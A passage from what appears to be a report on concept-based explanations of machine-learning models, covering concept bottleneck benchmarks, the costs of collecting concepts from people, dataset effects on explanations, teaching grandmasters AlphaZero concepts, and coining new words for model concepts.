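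The feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat. The training pictures included only six, but the test pictures included all ten. To imitate annotators who had seen only the training pictures, the researchers replaced the concept "pointed feet" with six narrower ones, one for each shape seen in training. For 40 per cent of the test robots, all six are false, so the vocabulary can't express whether the feet are pointed.

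The researchers compared this vocabulary with the right one and with three that software had labelled or chosen. The table shows the accuracy of a standard bottleneck model, except in the last three rows, which use a CLIP-based version. An ordinary network scored 88 per cent. For the last column, the researchers replaced every concept value with its true one for robots where a correction was likely to change the answer.

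| Concepts | Before corrections (%) | After corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From the true rule | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| With six foot shapes instead of "pointed feet" | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| The same, but labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 |

With the narrower foot concepts, the corrected model was right on 92 per cent of robots with familiar feet and 77 per cent of those with unfamiliar feet. With the true concept, it was right on 93 and 91 per cent. Using the narrower concepts therefore lowered accuracy almost entirely on robots with unfamiliar feet, which those concepts didn't cover. A test set with only the six familiar shapes would hardly have shown the difference.

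Models using the automated vocabularies became less accurate when someone corrected their concept values. To find out why, the researchers replaced each detector's score with its yes-or-no answer. This lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the models had been relying on leakage. The same problem appeared with photographs of skin lesions and of 25 bird species. On the birds, correcting every concept reduced the accuracy of a model with CLIP's labels from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent, but raised that of a model with human labels from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent. The bird figures come from a single run, but they show that comparing vocabularies by accuracy before checking the concept values can be misleading.

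#### Why the more flexible models failed

The researchers also tried three designs that let extra information from the picture reach the final prediction, which might have made up for the missing concept. None beat the ordinary network when they used the narrower foot concepts, even after corrections. Because the researchers knew what was missing, they could trace a different cause for each:

- **CEM** represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one value. Those numbers did contain the shape of unfamiliar feet. A new classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read it off with 99 per cent accuracy. One trained on familiar feet managed between 30 and 90 per cent, depending on the run. The information was there, but in a form that the final part of the model had never learned to use.
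- **ProbCBM** represents each concept as a range of likely values. A correction replaces the information from the picture with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Its detector couldn't recognise knees in the small pictures, so the two vectors for knees were almost identical. Correcting that concept discarded information and put almost nothing in its place.
- **ECBM** uses one internal description of the picture both to detect the concepts and to predict the label. Training it to detect an incomplete set of concepts made that description worse for predicting the label. When the researchers removed the concept training, accuracy rose by about 8 points.

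Marcou and colleagues' method wasn't among the designs tested. They also trained and tested on the same categories of birds and animals, so their results don't show whether unnamed variables would work on a property in an unfamiliar form.

#### An expert and a language model with the same accuracy

Language models can also label concepts, but the benchmark shows that overall accuracy isn't enough to judge them. The researchers compared a simulated expert with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. Both got about 80 per cent of concept values right, but the expert's corrections brought 42 per cent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, compared with 11 per cent for the language model's.

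The difference came from the answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The language model was right about knees only half the time, while the researchers had set the simulated expert's accuracy at 80 per cent for every concept. When they swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the results swapped too. A real expert's errors wouldn't be spread so evenly across concepts, so the comparison doesn't show that people label better than language models. The comment staff should check a labeller's accuracy separately for each concept, whether the labeller is a person or a program.

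### Where people still add something

The benchmark used simulated annotators instead of asking people to name a missing concept. The annotators listed the six foot shapes but didn't group them, though three are pointed and three are flat. A person comparing the shapes might well say "pointed", and could apply the word to a shape that never appeared in training. In a 2010 psychology study, Williams and Lombrozo used similar robots to investigate how explaining helps people discover new categories. Researchers could combine the benchmark with that study by showing participants the robots that a surrogate gets wrong and counting how many name the feet.

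The broader term is right for the benchmark because the researchers wrote "pointed" into the rule. It might be wrong for a trained model, which could have memorised the shapes it was trained on. Similarly, a moderator may know that "lamplighters" is one of several code words for the same group. "Contains a coded slur" is then the better concept for predicting what careful moderators would remove. To explain the comment model, the staff have to check whether it also flags the other code words, which the moderator can suggest. If it doesn't, "mentions lamplighters" is the accurate description, even though it sounds less meaningful.

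People can also judge concepts that software has proposed. In a hospital test of BC-LLM, four clinicians rated, from 1 to 3, how well they thought different concepts would predict whether heart-failure patients would be readmitted. They didn't know at first which method had produced each concept. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while those from the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians noted that some, such as whether staff had scheduled follow-up appointments, suggested things the hospital could change. Adding the concepts to the hospital's existing model raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.64, but with only 500 test patients, the margin of error was about 0.06.

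The clinicians' question works when the target is a true label. It would be a poor way to choose concepts for explaining a model, because clinicians would give a low rating to a concept that the model relies on by mistake. Flock's workers were also bad at ranking features by importance. It makes more sense to ask people whether a concept's name fits the examples and what else it should cover, and to use the tests to determine whether the model responds to the concept.

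Stammer and colleagues recommend a similar division of work. Their selection leaves a few dozen to a few hundred patterns instead of thousands, few enough for a person to check the automatic names. They also expect a person to notice when a correctly named pattern is a shortcut, something that happens to occur with the right answer in the training data. They haven't tested either kind of checking with people.

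For the comment model, the staff could first have a language model propose terms from phrases common among the mismatches. They would measure each term's gain automatically, then show participants the few that pass, along with comments the term does and doesn't apply to. Participants could correct a name such as "complaint about neighbours" when it doesn't fit, and spend the rest of their time on the mismatches that no proposed term explains.

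A language model can propose many terms quickly, which makes false gains more likely. If BC-LLM made 25 replacements and considered ten candidates each time, it would try 250 terms. In the earlier example, the best of 40 useless terms gained about 13 matches by chance. The best of 250 would gain about 17. BC-LLM splits the comments into random halves, but this doesn't remove the risk, because comments held back in one round can help to produce proposals in the next. The staff would still need to keep their third set of comments hidden from both the language model and the participants.

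## Costs, stopping and the limits of what people can supply

The staff still have 110 mismatches and want to ask a second group of people about them. They should first estimate what this second round will cost. Collecting answers is cheap, and most of the money goes toward testing them.

Suppose three people look at each of 40 pairs and spend a minute on each, which takes two hours in all. After merging synonyms, the staff have ten new terms. If three people label 1,000 comments for each term, at six seconds a label, that takes another 50 hours. The staff can save most of this time by labelling only 100 comments at first and continuing with the two terms that look most promising:

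| Work | Hours without a screen | Hours with a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Show 40 pairs to three people | 2 | 2 |
| Label ten terms on the first 100 comments | 5 | 5 |
| Label the other 900 comments | 45 (ten terms) | 9 (two terms) |
| Total | 52 | 16 |

These totals leave out the time staff spend merging answers and writing definitions. If the round uses new comments, people also have to label those comments for the four existing concepts unless detectors do it, which adds another 20 hours of work for people.

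Showing fewer pairs is a poor way to save money. Suppose, as before, that a tenth of the pairs contain a property and that each person who sees such a pair has a one-in-four chance of naming the property. With 40 pairs, the chance that somebody names it is about 91 per cent. Cutting the number to 20 saves one hour of staff time but lowers that chance to 70 per cent.

A screen of 100 comments can miss a useful term. Suppose a term would repair ten mismatches in the full 1,000 comments and break no matches. Each of those ten comments has a 90 per cent chance of falling outside the screen, so there is about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that the screen contains none of them. The screen is less likely to miss a stronger term. "Names a public figure" gained 70 matches in 1,000 comments, so it would gain about seven in a typical screen, though anything from two to twelve would be unsurprising. If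 a term passes the screen, the staff should calculate its gain from the other 900 comments, because it passed partly by doing well on the first 100.

To catch rarer terms, they can draw 50 of the screened comments from the 110 mismatches and 50 from the 890 matches. The chance of missing all ten comments then falls to about 0.2 per cent. But each sampled mismatch now represents 2.2 comments and each sampled match 17.8, so one broken match offsets eight repaired mismatches. This kind of screen is therefore good at finding terms that help, but it gives only a rough estimate of the harm they do.

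Few papers report what such work costs. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports paying crowdworkers $12 an hour and spending about $800 on 125 people. At that wage, the staff would pay $624 for 52 hours or $192 for 16, before any fee to the crowdsourcing site. Labelling 1,000 comments for one term would cost $60. Flock paid about $12 per question for 200 examples in most of its tasks, or also $60 per 1,000.

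Six seconds per label may be an overestimate. The crowdworkers in the 2022 study took a median of 17.4 seconds to check a picture for eight concepts, or about two seconds per concept, although people can take in a picture faster than they can read a comment. Building a detector adds little time, since volunteers in an earlier study needed only 24 minutes each.

Experts cost far more than crowdworkers, so the staff should use them only where their knowledge matters. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, experts would charge $2,400 for all 16 hours. If they look only at the pairs and crowdworkers do the labelling, the total is $468. For some experts, time is a tighter limit than money. In a chess experiment described later in this section, each grandmaster had time for only three or four concepts.

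### When to stop

One stopping rule compares the gain with the hours spent. Suppose some moderators in the second group recognise "lamplighters", and "contains a coded slur" gains 60 matches. A 16-hour round then gains 3.75 matches per hour. Only 50 mismatches remain, so a third round of the same length can't gain more than about three per hour. It will probably gain much less, because some of the 50 comments score too close to the cut-off to explain. If the best new term gains four matches, the rate is 0.25 per hour, and the staff could reasonably stop.

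That rate doesn't show whether the explanation is good enough, which depends on its use. Before the second round, the surrogate matches the model on 89 per cent of comments, which may be enough for a help page that describes what the model usually flags. But suppose the site wants to send a reason to everyone whose comment the model flags. The surrogate predicts only 315 of the 400 flags, or about 79 per cent, so the vocabulary can't explain the other 85. Adding the coded slur raises the number predicted to 375, or 94 per cent. Before they measure, the staff should set a target for the comments that the explanation will serve.

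The staff might also stop after several rounds without a useful term, but how strongly this suggests that no concept is missing depends on who took part. If each group independently has a 70 per cent chance of naming a missing concept, the chance that three groups all miss it is 0.3³, or under 3 per cent. But if the concept is a code word that nobody in any group knows, every group will miss it. The staff should therefore change the participants, or the way they choose cases, before counting another empty round as evidence.

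The planning program of Sreedharan and colleagues stops searching when it has used up its sampling budget or has no candidate concepts left. If someone can guarantee that the vocabulary is exhaustive, it also stops when one candidate remains. These rules determine when the program should ask for a new concept, but not how many rounds of asking are worthwhile.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose a test for a new concept that could help here. They are interested in AI systems that invent concepts for themselves, and they require a concept to save more description than it costs:

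L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

L(π) is the length of the new concept's definition. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find with the old vocabulary, and L′(f) is the corresponding length with the new vocabulary. The sums run over a family of tasks because almost any label would shorten the description of a single case.

The definition of "names a public figure" has 46 words. If the term saves eight words each time the staff explain a decision, then after six explanations it has saved more words than the definition contains. A term for a quirk that affects two comments a year will never make up for the length of its definition, even if it is accurate.

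Cao and Yang warn that the value of a new concept may show only after other concepts exist, so the present measure can reject a useful one. This is a reason against strict stopping rules. The comment staff, for example, could wrongly reject two terms that help only in combination. They should keep a list of rejected terms and their labels, which takes almost no effort, and test those terms again whenever the vocabulary changes.

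### Why a longer vocabulary can explain less

Every added term also makes an explanation more work to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this in 2022, along with two other often overlooked influences on explanations. They explained a model's outputs rather than the true labels. The model sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields.

The first influence was the choice of pictures. The researchers fitted one surrogate on the 19,733 pictures in a collection called ADE20k and another on the 10,103 in Pascal. People had already labelled the concepts in both collections, so detector errors did not affect the explanations. The explained model and the method were the same for both, but the explanations differed greatly. For the "hockey arena" output, the most important concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, and were "plaything" and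 "road" with Pascal. For "cornfield", "dog" was among the top concepts only with Pascal.

The collections have different lists of concepts, which may account for some of this. But "grandstand" is on both lists, and it mattered to the explanation of "hockey arena" with only one of the collections. The researchers suspect that the mix of pictures is a cause, since 12 per cent of the pictures in Pascal contain a dog, compared with 0.5 per cent in ADE20k.

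Two other methods gave similar results. One names individual units of the network after the concepts that activate them. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names from the two collections. For example, one unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The other method, TCAV, produces a vector for each concept from each collection. For 32 concepts that occurred in both, the two vectors had an average similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This result is harder to interpret, because a layer with many activations may contain several quite different directions that all separate the same pictures.

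Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures similar to those the model was trained on, and limit the explanation to such pictures. The comment staff can follow this advice more easily than most researchers because they can sample the site's own traffic.

#### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the output

The second influence was how easily a model can learn the concepts. If an explanation attributes the "bathroom" output to a bathtub, the network should be able to recognise bathtubs at least as well as bathrooms. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a standard network's activations and scored the classifiers on average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. For the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, it was 2.3 per cent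 for the attributes and 65.9 per cent for the species.

They also looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten randomly chosen scenes. Every scene had at least one concept harder to recognise than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9 per cent for "toilet" to 9.6 per cent for "screen door".

Some of the difference may come from training, because the scene model was trained directly on scenes, while the concept classifiers used activations from a network trained for something else. But the results were similar when the researchers used activations from a network trained on scenes. They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that a model can easily learn, but note that an easy concept may still be the wrong one.

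#### How many concepts people could handle

The third part of the study tested whether people could use the explanations. Each of the 125 participants saw ten pictures. One group had ten example pictures for each possible output, and the other groups had a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants with a list ticked the concepts they saw, and the computer used their ticks to calculate the surrogate's score for four scenes. These participants then guessed which scene the model had predicted.

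| Explanation | Median time per picture (seconds) | Concepts present that people ticked (%) | Model's outputs predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example pictures | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

For the three lists, the last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene was the model's output. The researchers used only pictures for which the surrogate was right when given the true concept values. Ticking every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100 per cent, but people's mistakes lowered the score to about 64. Fidelity measured with correct labels can greatly overstate how well readers will predict the model. The longer lists took more time without improving the results, and none of the lists did much better than examples. Scores varied widely between participants, so the small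 differences in the last column mean little.

Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each one matched the model. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based on participants' stated preferences, and nobody tried to use an explanation with 64 concepts. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

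A vocabulary can therefore become harder to use as it becomes more complete. But the limit applies to how many concepts a reader sees at once, so the comment staff could keep 50 in the vocabulary and mention only the two or three that account for a particular decision.

### What more asking cannot fix

People tend to propose what they expect to find. Asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent, because the right answer then stands out from scattered wrong ones. But if everyone wrongly assumes that a moderation model responds to hostility, a hundred participants will mostly give that same answer.

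Researchers can make this mistake too. In 2017, OpenAI reported that one unit in a language network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) find this label reasonable at first glance, but say it encourages people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. They suggest using a separate word for the machine's version, sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out.

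People may also use one word for different things. One participant might count "I'll see you in court" as a threat, while another counts only threats of violence. If the model responds only to threats of violence, the first person's labels will make "threat" look like a poor predictor. Asking for more concepts won't help, because "threat" is already on the list. The staff have to compare the two people's labels and split the concept.

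Kambhampati and colleagues call this kind of repair vocabulary reconciliation, a term that also covers adding people's concepts to the program's list and teaching people concepts that the program uses. They warn that a program may force an old term onto a new concept when it must infer what someone means without being told in words. Suppose a program watches a moderator remove comments and tries to work out her rule. If she is removing the coded slur and the program has no concept for it, the program may settle on "insult" because that fits slightly better than "threat".

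Their remedy is for the program to keep some uncertainty about every explanation it considers. A program that considers only "insult" and "threat" will favour one of them even if neither fits, as with the rules for identifying bees. Suppose instead that it starts by giving a probability of 10 per cent to a concept it doesn't have and 45 per cent to each of the other two. If the moderator's removals have a probability of 0.002 under "insult", 0.001 under "threat" and 0.02 under the unknown concept, the updated probabilities are 27 per cent for "insult" and 60 per cent for the unknown concept, so the program should ask the moderator. The 0.02 is the weak point, because it is hard to say how well an unspecified concept would fit.

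### Teaching people a concept without a name

Sometimes people have no word for a concept a model uses. Sreedharan and colleagues expect this when the user isn't an expert, or when a program has learned about something new from experience. People may still be able to learn the concept from examples, and the best-known attempt to teach them comes from chess.

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its activations still accurately predict many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

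AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, a⁺, with those along a worse one, a⁻. They looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · a⁺(t) ≥ v · a⁻(t)

at every step t, and reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose one with few non-zero entries.

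They then checked whether another program could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because they weren't consistently more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Together, the two filters would leave fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates.

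Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the surviving concepts. For each concept, a grandmaster attempted about four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them and then attempted about four new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
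| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept's gain is a whole number of puzzles. The improvement would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11 per cent of the time.

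The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have learned something more general from seeing AlphaZero's solutions, such as to look for strange moves in every puzzle. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they ruled out such general learning by training it on random positions for comparison, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the study, describes some of the failures. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted more familiar strategies. One concept involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster who studied it had found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying it, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because the opponent could try to keep the extra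 material. The researchers suggest giving people more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero.

Even a successful lesson didn't produce a name for the concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square to provoke a pawn move, which weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues describe this concept in a few sentences and caution that they may not have captured it fully. The grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four, which isn't yet accurate enough for a concept detector.

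The comment staff could try something similar with a group of comments that people can't name, even if participants have marked it "no pattern". Participants would guess which of 20 comments belong to the group, study the answers and try another 20. A second set of participants would study unrelated comments. If only the first set improves, people can learn to recognise the pattern, and the staff can start looking for a name.

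### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend inventing words for such concepts. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe these concepts at length, but argue that a short word is easier to reuse and combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". They also think the difference between human and model concepts is more likely to grow than to disappear without help as models get larger, because models that outperform people will have concepts that people lack.

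Their method adds the word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the researchers add a list for the new word. They train only this list, using pairs of responses in which one shows the concept and the other doesn't, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

The researchers first trained words for two human concepts, the length and the variety of responses, and both helped to control the model. The third word stood for one of the model's own concepts, which is the kind that matters for explanation. It referred to responses that the model itself rated highly. On a five-point scale, the model gave its responses an average of 3.8 when asked for extremely good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite. When asked for the opposite kind of response to a recipe question, the model refused, which suggested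 that it rated refusals poorly. The difference in ratings is small, and the experiment didn't test whether people had learned what the word meant. The researchers say that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked a model to explain its new words. They trained a word for each of seven kinds of response in a small language model and asked the model for a description and for synonyms. To test an answer, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved in the same way:

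score = (behaviour with the answer − usual behaviour) / (behaviour in the training examples − usual behaviour)

Like completeness, this score is 0 for no effect and 1 for full recovery. The table gives scores as percentages, and those above 100 mean the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

| Kind of response | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
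| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Uses "like" often | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refuses | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The descriptions usually worked, but the one for overusing "like" missed most of the habit, even though any reader would notice it. All seven kinds of response already had ordinary names, because the researchers had produced the training examples with instructions such as "flatter the user". The results therefore don't show that a model can describe a concept people have no words for.

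Hewitt and Tafjord's team asked a model for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they prompted it with "give me a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The team call words that work as synonyms for a model but not for people "machine-only synonyms". Such a word would be useless in a vocabulary for people, however well it predicted the outputs, because readers would take it in its ordinary sense. The staff should therefore test a name on people as well as on the model.

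Software can also mishandle coined words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word with a recent coinage of similar meaning nearly halved machine translation quality on average. If the staff use a language model to label comments for a coined concept, they should give it the definition and examples each time.

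Most missing concepts in the comment model won't need a new word, because an ordinary phrase such as "quotes someone else's insult" is short and clear enough. A coined word is worth trying when people can recognise a pattern but every familiar name for it misleads them. The staff would give labellers the word with 20 examples and 20 near misses, then measure how often they agree on new comments. If the labellers can't agree, the staff should drop the word and report that part of the gap as unnamed.
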